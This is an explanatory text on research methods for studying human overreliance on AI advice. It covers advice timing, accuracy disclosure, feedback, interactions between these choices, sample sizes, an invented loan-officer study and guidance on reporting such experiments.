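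Limiting feedback to a practice round is a useful compromise for jobs where people can be trained but later see few outcomes. When outcomes depend heavily on luck, it may help to report them in groups. A participant who learns that 3 of the last 10 defendants rated at 30% broke the terms of release can see that the estimates were sound, which no single outcome could show.

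## Why a result from one setup may not hold in another

Researchers have tested only some combinations of advice timing, accuracy disclosure and feedback, so people often have to apply a result to a setup that nobody has studied. The level of overreliance may differ in the new setup, even if a remedy for it still works. The remedy may also work less well or backfire. In other cases, the original study may have measured something other than overreliance.

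### Three ways a result can fail

Suppose a training video about the AI's typical mistakes lowers acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 35% when the advice appears with the case, and from 30% to 15% in a two-step design. The acceptance rates differ between the two setups, but the video's benefit is the same, because it prevents 15 errors for every 100 wrong recommendations in both.

The video's benefit is equal in the two designs when measured in percentage points, but not when measured as a share of errors. The video removes 30% of the errors under concurrent advice and half of them in the two-step design, so a researcher comparing these shares would conclude that it works better in the two-step design. A hospital that wants to know how many errors the video will prevent should compare percentage points.

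A remedy's effect can also shrink or reverse in the new setup, which statisticians call an interaction. In a hypothetical experiment, participants who get no feedback assume the AI is nearly always right. Telling them it is right 80% of the time lowers their acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 40%. Other participants get feedback after each case, see several early errors and accept only 25% of wrong advice. Telling them the same accuracy figure reassures them, and their acceptance rises to 32%.

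The puzzles about sick aliens may be a real example of an interaction, since requiring a first answer lowered overreliance by 15 percentage points under time pressure and by 5 without it. Researchers can easily miss interactions because finding one means comparing two differences that each contain random error. Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many participants as detecting an equally large difference between two groups. A report that a remedy's effect "did not differ significantly" between setups is therefore often weak evidence that the effect carries over.

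Studies can also seem to disagree because they use "overreliance" for different quantities. Suppose a course makes people better at comparing faces but doesn't change how they treat advice. When the AI is wrong, they would make the same error without help in 40% of cases before the course and 20% after. In the remaining cases, they switch to the wrong advice 25% of the time, both before and after. If they keep every answer the AI agrees with, their final answers match the AI's error in 55% of cases before the course and 40% after. A study that measures overreliance by final answers would therefore report a drop, while one that uses the switch rate would report no change.

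Overreliance falls from 55% to 40% if a study counts every final answer that matches wrong advice, but stays at 25% if it counts only right answers that participants abandoned. Researchers who recorded participants' first answers can settle this kind of disagreement by calculating both rates from their data. But they have to test a remedy in both setups to find out whether its effect depends on the setup.

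### Which combinations researchers have tested

Most experiments on the three choices changed one of them and kept the other two the same for everyone. The table covers the main ones, along with two that used concurrent advice. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment, and *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of long case series. "Not varied" means all participants had the same arrangement.

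| Study | Timing | Accuracy disclosure | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen (bail, loans) | Concurrent or two-step | Not varied | None or per-case, the latter only with concurrent advice |
| Yin and colleagues (speed dating) | Two-step | No figure, or 50% to 95% | Summary, halfway through |
| Rechkemmer and Yin (speed dating) | Two-step | 60% or 90%, plus confidence scores | Summary, halfway through |
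| Lu and Yin (speed dating) | Two-step | No figure | None, or the AI's score on early cases |
| Buçinca and colleagues (meals) | Concurrent, two-step, on-demand or delayed | Not varied | Not varied |
| Swaroop and colleagues (puzzles) | Concurrent or two-step | Not varied | Not varied |
| Kokje and colleagues (faces) | Concurrent, on-demand or conditional | No figure, but a warning about errors | Not varied |
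| Fogliato and colleagues (veterinary X-rays) | Concurrent or two-step | Not varied | Not varied |
| Everett and colleagues (diagnoses) | Before or after the doctor's answer | Not varied | Not varied |
| Boyd and colleagues (fake faces) | Concurrent | No figure, a true one or a false one | Not varied |
| He and colleagues (loans) | Two-step | No figure, 75%, or 75% with an analogy | Not varied |
| Bhattacharya and colleagues (game show) | Two-step | No figure or a true one | Not varied |
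| Ahn and colleagues (speed dating) | Two-step | Not varied | None or per-case |
| Jones and colleagues (quiz questions) | Two-step | Not varied | None or per-case |
| Agarwal and colleagues (fact-checking) | Concurrent | A probability for each case, in more or less detail | Per-case |
| Zhang and colleagues (biographies) | Concurrent | Not reported | Not reported |
| *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (diseases) | Two-step | Not reported | Not reported |

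None of these studies varied timing and stated accuracy together. An accuracy figure might matter less to people who have already committed to an answer, but the only available check is to compare separate experiments. Stated accuracy had a modest effect in Yin and colleagues' two-step design and a smaller one in Boyd and colleagues' concurrent setup. The two experiments also differed in their tasks and group sizes, so timing may not explain the difference.

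The evidence on how timing and per-case feedback interact has a similar gap. Green and Chen tested both but gave no feedback in their two-step condition, so their results can't show whether feedback would have harmed people who answered first. None of the studies compared on-demand or conditional advice with and without per-case feedback, and the two studies of clinicians varied only the timing.

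Researchers know most about how stated accuracy and summary feedback combine. Yin and colleagues found that stated accuracy had less effect after participants learned the AI's score than before, and so did Rechkemmer and Yin. But participants had also seen more cases by then, so experience with the task could explain part of the drop.

There is some evidence that results carry over between tasks when the setup stays the same. Green and Chen's experimental conditions ranked similarly for bail and loan decisions, though participants estimated a probability in both tasks.

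### Other features that can look like effects of the setup

Two experiments can share all three choices and still produce different rates of overreliance. Zhang and colleagues noticed that studies reporting overreliance often gave participants 20 to 50 cases in a row, and suspected that tired participants stop checking. They asked 47 participants to read 50 short biographies and pick each subject's occupation from five options, with the AI's prediction displayed above the text. Each block of five biographies included exactly one wrong prediction.

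Among people who did all 50 biographies in one sitting, the fitted rate of agreement with wrong predictions rose from about 47% in the first block to about 60% in the last, while the time they spent on each biography fell by more than half. Other participants took breaks of at least an hour between blocks, which should have reduced overreliance if fatigue caused the rise. But the two groups did not clearly differ, and one analysis found more overreliance among people who had breaks.

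This does not rule out fatigue, because participants complained about the number of sessions, and 47 people is a very small sample for four groups. People may also come to trust an AI more as they use it. Either way, a 40-case experiment could find more overreliance than a ten-case one for reasons unrelated to timing, disclosure or feedback. Overreliance may not always rise, since the fact-checkers studied by Agarwal and colleagues also sped up over the session with little effect on their accuracy.

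The effort of checking the advice also differs between tasks. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that people weigh this effort against what they stand to gain. For example, if a right answer pays 10 cents and the AI is right 80% of the time, perfect checking gains an average of 2 cents per case. Checking is then worthwhile only to someone who would make the effort for less than 2 cents. At 95% accuracy the gain falls to half a cent, which would explain why telling people that the AI is highly accurate makes them accept more wrong advice.

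In five studies, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations did not reduce overreliance when the maze was easy, but did when it was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much quicker to check. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced overreliance more. People also relied less on wrong advice when a right answer paid more.

Yin and colleagues, by contrast, found that a bonus for correct speed-dating predictions had no significant effect on how often people followed the AI. The difference makes sense if payment works by encouraging people to check the AI's answers. Participants can trace a path through a maze to see whether it reaches the exit, but they can't check whether a stranger wanted a second date. Encouraging people to think harder may therefore fail to reduce overreliance in tasks where more thought doesn't help them judge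 the AI's advice.

The mix of answers the AI gives can matter even when its accuracy stays the same. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 46 people diagnosed fictitious patients in Europe with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, after instructions that described dengue as very rare there. Each person worked with two AIs, one trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other mostly on dengue cases. The second AI therefore diagnosed dengue far more often, but the researchers chose the patients so that each AI was right exactly half the time.

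| | Balanced AI | AI trained mostly on dengue |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | 55% | 12% |
| Switched to wrong advice after a right first answer | 42% | 25% |

Participants rejected most of the advice from the AI trained mostly on dengue, including nearly all the advice that would have corrected them, although this AI looks safer if judged only by the second row. The researchers suggest that people noticed its bias and stopped relying on it. The two AIs also advised on different cases, and the second AI's cases included more dengue, so participants may simply have found its right answers implausible.

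As the session went on, participants working with this AI also chose dengue more often in their first answers, before seeing its advice on the case. The AI can therefore influence the first answers that a two-step design uses as a baseline, and the switch-based rate does not measure that influence.

This study's overreliance rates can't be compared directly with those of Zhang and colleagues, who counted every match with wrong advice.

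### Using one experiment to predict others

Agarwal and colleagues make the strongest case that results can carry over. They used data from one setup to predict how accurate people would be in several others. Their participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. The AI gave each statement a calibrated probability of being true, so about 70% of the statements it rated at 70% were true. Participants saw this probability with the statement, could look things up online, and learned the correct answer after each judgment.

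The method requires the researcher to estimate one curve, *V*(*x*), the share of statements that people classify correctly when the AI's figure is *x*. At a figure of 50%, for example, people were right 62% of the time. The curve is a "sufficient statistic", because the researcher needs no other information about how people think. If a new system will show people certain figures, their predicted accuracy is:

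the sum, over all the figures shown, of (share of cases with figure *x*) × *V*(*x*)

This works only if people's accuracy depends on the figure alone, not on the wording or how the system arrived at the figure. For example, people must be equally accurate when a 50% means the AI has no idea and when it is an average of cases where the AI is nearly certain in opposite directions.

This assumption can hold even if people aren't rational. They can underweight the AI, or put in less effort when it sounds confident, as long as they react to the same figure in the same way. The assumption generally fails if people and the AI draw on the same information. Suppose they always reach the same view. When the AI's actual confidence is 50%, people are right half the time. If the system displays an averaged 50% for cases where the AI's actual confidence is 100% and its answer is right, people are also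 certain and right, so the same figure goes with 100% accuracy.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the curve in July 2024 from 1,501 people, who each judged 30 statements. They used it to predict the results of other ways of using the AI, and tested those predictions on 2,000 new people that September. In two of the arrangements, the AI decided the cases where it was confident and people decided the rest.

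| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People see the AI's figure for every statement | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People see one of three broad figures (24%, 57% or 81%) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People get no figure for individual statements | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people see its figure for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its figure | 74.8% | 74.7% |

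Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. The first row repeats the original arrangement, so its gap reflects differences between the two groups of participants or sessions. The other four rows test whether the curve holds in other arrangements. The method ranked the main alternatives correctly.

It was less accurate in predicting how much the AI would help. It predicted that showing the AI's figure for every statement would raise accuracy by 6.2 points compared with showing none, but the actual increase was 3.5 points. This is probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also somewhat easy for people, so people without the AI did better than predicted. An error of one or two points in each predicted accuracy level can therefore add up to a large error in the estimated benefit of a remedy.

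People's own assessments of the statements were only weakly correlated with the AI's. The correlation would probably be stronger in radiology, where the person and the AI examine the same X-ray, so the method needs to be tested again there.

The experiment also can't show whether results carry over between timings or forms of feedback. Every participant saw the advice with the statement and got feedback after each statement, and Agarwal and colleagues excluded systems in which people answer before seeing the advice. A researcher could estimate a separate curve for a two-step design or for a setup without feedback. The curve measures accuracy, but the researchers show that a similar curve could measure how often people follow the AI.

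A remedy that works for one group of people may still fail for another, as a comparison with the earlier radiology experiment shows. Both radiologists and fact-checkers gave the AI too little weight relative to their own views. In a model where the ideal weight is about 1 for each source, radiologists mainly undervalued the AI, giving it 0.26 and themselves 0.87, while fact-checkers mainly overvalued their own judgment, giving the AI 0.8 and themselves 1.6. Persuading people that the AI is reliable might therefore help radiologists. For fact-checkers, the researchers estimate that correcting their view of the AI would raise accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for correcting their overconfidence.

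### What meta-analyses can attribute to design

A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments, may help show which design choices matter. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone.

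They recorded eleven features of each study, including the type of task and whether the AI gave explanations or confidence levels, but not when the advice appeared or whether participants learned the AI's overall accuracy or got feedback. The feature called "experimental design" records only whether the same people worked both with and without the AI. Studies that used the same people found a larger benefit over working alone (0.74 standard deviations) than studies that used different people (0.52).

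The outcome in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis was performance, which combines the effects of accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice, so the analysis can't show what caused overreliance. Results also varied far more between experiments than chance would explain, and much of that variation remained after the researchers considered the features they had recorded. Timing, disclosure and feedback could account for some of it, but we can't tell how much from this analysis.

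The feature most strongly linked to the results was whether people or the AI did better alone. In one set of experiments, the interface, the source of participants and the AI's accuracy (73%) were the same for several tasks, but whether people with the AI did better than the AI alone depended on the task. People correctly spotted 55% of fake hotel reviews alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to follow it every time. They correctly classified 81% of bird pictures alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either did separately.

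An update by the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents find the studies and extract the data. The overall pattern is the same as in the 2024 analysis, but explanations are now associated with a larger benefit over working alone, whereas the earlier analysis found no significant difference. The newer studies used different AIs and tasks, so this doesn't show that explanations have become more useful.

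Vaccaro and colleagues warn that features of studies overlap and that their analysis can't separate them. The same would be true of advice timing, accuracy disclosure and feedback. If studies with feedback also tended to use easier tasks, an improvement that came from the tasks could look like an effect of feedback in a meta-analysis.

### Laboratory setups and actual use

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), participants made eight decisions in a two-step design and never learned whether they were right. People in many jobs don't find out either, but eight decisions in one session can't reproduce months of use, during which a worker may hear about the AI's mistakes from colleagues or customers.

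When an outcome arrives late, people must also work out which advice caused it. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) examines this with games in which several AI advisors make recommendations at each decision point. The researchers tracked how the result of one game affected the player's strategy in the next. Experiments that give feedback after each case avoid this problem because each outcome corresponds to a single recommendation.

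Developers also update their models, so users' experience with them can become outdated. Someone who has learned that a face recognition system confuses men with beards may keep checking those pairs after an update fixes the problem, and miss new errors elsewhere. Agarwal and colleagues used their 2024 curve to forecast the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. They predict the best arrangement would leave people 14% of the statements instead of 46%, and that involving people at all would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The forecast assumes people would respond to the newer model's figures as they did to the older one's, which the researchers did not test.

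People who use a chatbot also choose when to consult it, and they probably ask about the cases they find hard. Suppose an AI would be wrong on 10 of 100 cases, but a worker asks about only 20 of them, including 6 of the 10. An experiment that shows advice on all 100 would measure the worker's response to four errors they would never have seen at work. It would also give the worker correct advice on many easy cases, which could make the AI seem more reliable than it is on the cases people ask about.

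Many experiments also require an answer to every case, while people outside the laboratory can often say that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice made participants about 16 percentage points less likely to withhold judgment and lowered their share of correct answers by about 18 points. Higher stakes did not significantly change either effect. An experiment that forces people to answer would not measure the harm done when wrong advice persuades someone to answer when they would otherwise have withheld judgment.

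## Planning an experiment that tests its own setup

An experimenter can find out whether a result depends on the setup by varying part of the setup within the experiment. The planning has four steps:

1. Describe the real use that the experiment should imitate.
2. Choose a measure of overreliance that suits it.
3. Match the timing of the advice, the accuracy disclosure and the feedback to that use.
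4. Vary the choice most likely to change the answer.

### An invented study of loan officers

Suppose a lender wants to know how often its loan officers follow an AI's wrong recommendations. For each application, the AI's recommendation to approve or decline appears on the screen with the applicant's details. The AI was right 92.5% of the time in a test on the lender's past loans, but nobody has told the officers this. They don't find out whether a borrower repaid until years later, if at all.

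The participants should be loan officers, because Raees and Papangelis warn that online crowd workers give only a general picture of how people decide with AI. The cases can be past applications with known outcomes, which excludes applications the lender rejected.

The lender cares about how many AI errors its officers miss, so the main measure is the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that officers' final answers match. To imitate current use, the experiment should show the advice with the application and give officers no accuracy figure or feedback.

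Showing advice together with the application can be more realistic, but it hides which answers the advice changed. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) notes that when workers see recommendations before choosing, an employer may need days or months to identify which workers rely on them most.

A realistic setup may also leave out information that participants need to decide well. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) argues that experimenters can call decisions biased only if a perfectly rational person could have found the best decision from what participants were told. That person would need to know how the experimenter scores answers and how the AI's recommendations relate to outcomes. Experimenters could show this relationship with a sample of past cases and their outcomes. Of 39 studies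 that found fault with people's decisions, only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

By this standard, the lender can count the errors that get through, but it can't conclude that its officers are poor judges of advice, because they don't know how good the AI is. The lender should at least tell them how it scores mistakes. An officer who thinks a default is ten times as bad as a lost customer will sensibly decline more loans than one who thinks the two are equally bad.

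### Choosing what to vary

A design choice is worth varying if earlier evidence suggests that it matters and if how it will be set in real use is uncertain or could change. Feedback can have large effects, but the lender can't provide it in real use because loan outcomes take years to be known, so the study should leave feedback out for all participants.

The lender could, however, ask officers to answer before they see the advice, and it is considering showing the AI's accuracy on the screen. Requiring a first answer lowered overreliance by 15 percentage points on the timed puzzles, while showing people a high accuracy figure has usually made them follow advice more often. The main experiments on these choices never varied both together, so they don't show how the two effects combine.

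For a job where outcomes arrive quickly, feedback might be the better feature to vary. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which gave no feedback to people judging ages from photographs, suggests that future studies show participants the true answer, the AI's accuracy, or how well both the AI and their own initial beliefs performed. Comparing these kinds of feedback could show whether people learn about the AI, about themselves, or neither.

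### Testing every combination

A factorial design tests every combination of two or more choices. The loan study has two choices with two options each, which makes four groups, and the experimenter randomly assigns each officer to one of them. The results might look like this:

| Wrong advice accepted | Advice with the application | Advice after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| No accuracy figure | 50% | 40% |
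| Figure of 92.5% | 55% | 55% |

Two separate experiments could easily miss the interaction between advice timing and the accuracy figure. One that varied timing without the figure would show that giving a first answer before seeing the advice lowers overreliance by 10 points. Another that varied the figure with concurrent advice would show that the figure raises overreliance by 5 points. Adding the two effects predicts 45% overreliance among officers who give a first answer and see the figure, but the rate is 55%, because a first answer lowers overreliance only among officers who haven't seen the figure.

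The experimenter can't detect this interaction without the fourth group. A later experiment could add that group, but its participants or instructions might also differ from those in the first. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* (Montgomery, Peters and Little, 2003) says that only factorial trials allow researchers to investigate interactions.

If the choices don't interact, the design also needs fewer officers than two separate experiments, because every officer contributes to both comparisons. The experimenter can compare everyone who answered first with everyone who didn't, whatever they saw about accuracy. In the example, though, this comparison gives an average benefit of 5 points, which is wrong for both rows of the table. Kahan, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials*, therefore recommend that researchers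 report the estimated interaction and its precision alongside each main comparison. They also advise against using a test for interaction to choose the analysis, because this can bias the results.

The research methods blog Data Colada describes the common mistake of inferring an interaction because one effect is significant and the other isn't. For example, a first answer might lower overreliance by a significant 10 points without the accuracy figure and by a nonsignificant 7 points with it. The 3-point difference could easily be chance, so the experimenter has to test it directly.

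### How many people the study needs

An AI that is right 92.5% of the time makes three errors in 40 applications, so only three of an officer's 40 answers can show overreliance.

Suppose the lender wants to detect a fall in overreliance from 50% to 40%. If every answer were independent of the others, the number needed in each group would be:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 385

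The 0.1 is the difference to detect. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of 0.1, at 80%. The second bracket describes how much yes-or-no answers vary at these two rates.

But answers from the same person are not independent, since an officer who accepts one error is more likely to accept another. The correlation *r* describes how strongly they go together. It is 0 if one answer tells us nothing about the next, and 1 if each officer accepts either all the errors or none. If each person sees *m* cases with wrong advice, the number of people per group is:

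385 × (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *m*

| Wrong-advice cases per person | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 385 | 385 |
| 3 | 154 | 205 | 257 |
| 10 | 73 | 142 | 212 |
| 20 | 56 | 129 | 202 |

At *r* = 0.3, the experiment needs at least about 116 people per group, however many errors each person sees. The experimenter can estimate *r* from a pilot or from earlier data on a similar task.

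The formula doesn't allow for differences between cases. If every officer sees the same three errors and one of them is glaring, the result may depend more on that application than on the officers. Drawing each officer's cases at random from a larger pool reduces this problem.

Many experiments are smaller than this calculation requires. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) had 40 people in each of eight conditions, and *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) had 45 per condition. These experiments addressed other questions, and their samples may be large enough for those. But at *r* = 0.3, an experiment with 40 to 45 people per condition could reliably detect only differences in overreliance of at least 16 or 17 percentage points, even with unlimited cases per person.

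### The price of detecting an interaction

Estimating an interaction as precisely as a simple difference of the same size takes about four times as many people in total. Gelman (2023) explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* that the interaction's standard error is twice that of a comparison between two halves of the same sample, and halving a standard error takes four times as many people.

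With three errors per officer and *r* = 0.3, a simple comparison of two timings needs 2 × 205 = 410 officers. The table shows the approximate total for a two-by-two study in which a first answer lowers overreliance by 10 points when there is no accuracy figure. The names for the patterns come from *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*

| Effect of a first answer when officers see the figure | Pattern | Size of interaction | Officers needed |
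|---|---|---|---|
| Raises overreliance by 10 points | Reversed | 20 points | 410 |
| No effect | Fully attenuated | 10 points | 1,640 |
| Lowers overreliance by 5 points | Partially attenuated | 5 points | 6,560 |

Gelman considers it a reasonable default to assume that an interaction is half as large as the average effect, and detecting one that size with the same power takes 16 times the sample size. A study with 80% power to detect the average effect has only 10% power to detect such an interaction. If the interaction is significant, the estimate will on average be more than three times too large.

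Few lenders employ 1,640 loan officers. Each officer could instead work under both timings, in random order and with different applications, so that the analysis compares officers with themselves. If an officer's tendency to accept errors carries over fully from one timing to the other, the simple comparison needs 385 × (1 − *r*) ÷ *m* officers in total, or about 90 instead of 410. Testing the 10-point interaction would take about 360 officers, half of whom would see the accuracy figure throughout.

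This design needs fewer officers, but experiencing one timing can change how people respond to the other, as seems to have happened in the puzzle experiment. If the lender still can't recruit enough officers, it would do better to answer one question well with two groups than to run four groups that are too small.

### Why adding more AI errors is costly

Raising the number of errors from 3 to 10 in 40 cases cuts the required sample from 205 to 142 people per group. It also lowers the AI's observed accuracy from 92.5% to 75%. Even without feedback, officers may notice more implausible recommendations and become warier, and feedback would make the errors obvious. The study would then measure reliance on a worse AI than the one the lender uses. The 92.5% figure on the screen would also mislead officers about the AI's accuracy in the session.

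Each officer would have to judge about 133 applications to see 10 errors without the AI's accuracy being lowered, and tired officers may check less carefully. Recruiting more people is usually better. If that is impossible, the experimenter can give one group the AI's real error rate and check whether that group responds to wrong advice in roughly the same way as the other participants.

Extra errors also distort the officers' overall accuracy. Officers who accept 90% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice would be right on 80% of cases in a session with 10 errors, but on 87% at the AI's real accuracy. The experimenter should therefore report acceptance of right and wrong advice separately, so that readers can recalculate overall accuracy for other error rates.

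### Official guidance on reader studies

Regulators face similar choices when they assess software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images. Manufacturers often test it in a reader study, in which clinicians interpret a set of images with and without the software. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), nonbinding guidance from the US regulator of medical devices, lists the timing of the software's output among the things that can affect clinicians' performance. It recommends that the way clinicians read images in the study match the software's intended use:

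- For software meant as a second look, clinicians read each image alone and then see the marks immediately. This is a two-step design.
- For software meant for use during the reading, clinicians read the images in two separate sessions. They have the software for half of the images in the first session and for the other half in the second. The sessions should be at least four weeks apart, so that clinicians don't remember the images.

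The FDA sees two weaknesses in the first design. The extra time might improve the final reading, and clinicians might report too little in their unaided reading, which would exaggerate the software's benefit. It suggests addressing the second weakness by withholding the software's output on a random share of the images and revealing which ones only after the unaided reading.

The loan study could use this idea. Officers who don't know whether advice will follow have more reason to take their first answer seriously. The same uncertainty might have prevented the surprisingly poor first answers in the kidney-disease trial. The drawback is that the lender's real tool always gives advice, so the experiment would match real use less closely.

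The guidance also lets manufacturers include more abnormal or difficult images than clinicians normally see, but it recommends against choosing images by how the software performs on them. An overreliance study that adds AI errors chooses images this way. This is defensible if the study measures only how people respond to errors, but it would give a misleading estimate of the tool's overall benefit.

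The FDA mainly wants to know whether software improves diagnosis, so it recommends measures of clinicians' accuracy, which don't necessarily show how often clinicians accept the software's errors.

### What to preregister and report

Researchers preregister a study by recording their plan publicly before they collect data, which makes it harder to pick a favorable measure or analysis afterwards. For an overreliance experiment, the plan should state:

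- the main measure, with its formula and the cases it counts
- the main comparison, whether the researchers expect an interaction, and whether they will measure it in percentage points or as a ratio
- the smallest difference worth detecting, the number of people, the number of wrong-advice cases per person and the assumed value of *r*
- how the researchers will select cases and exclude participants
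- how the analysis will handle repeated answers from the same person and to the same case

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, also calls for a single main outcome and a pilot of the full procedure. For new claims about AI's effects, it sets the significance threshold at 0.005 instead of 0.05, which would raise the 385 in the sample-size calculation to about 652. The stricter threshold makes sense for a finding that could shape regulation, but a lender choosing between two screen layouts may reasonably accept a higher risk of a false positive.

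The published report should include the exact instructions and screenshots. Readers also need to know:

- when the advice appeared, and whether participants could change a first answer
- what participants were told about the AI's accuracy, where the figure came from and how accurate the AI was on the cases they saw
- what feedback participants received and when
- which version of the AI produced the advice, or that the researchers simulated it
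- how often participants accepted right and wrong advice in every group

Medical researchers already have checklists that cover part of this. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presents CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomized trials. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, which covers small early studies where the AI affects real patients' care.

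| | FDA guidance | CONSORT-AI | DECIDE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the advice appeared | Yes | Only through the standard item on how and when patients received an intervention | Yes |
| Users' instructions or training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What users were told about the AI's accuracy | Not specifically | Not specifically | Not specifically |
| Whether users learned the right answers | Not specifically | Not specifically | Not specifically |

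Both checklists call for more detail about the AI than many overreliance papers give. CONSORT-AI requires the version of the algorithm, an explanation of how its output contributed to decisions, and an analysis of its errors or a reason for omitting one. Under DECIDE-AI, researchers report how often users agreed with the AI and why they departed from its recommendations. They should report agreement separately for right and wrong advice. Researchers using either checklist should also add what users were told about the AI's accuracy and what feedback users received.
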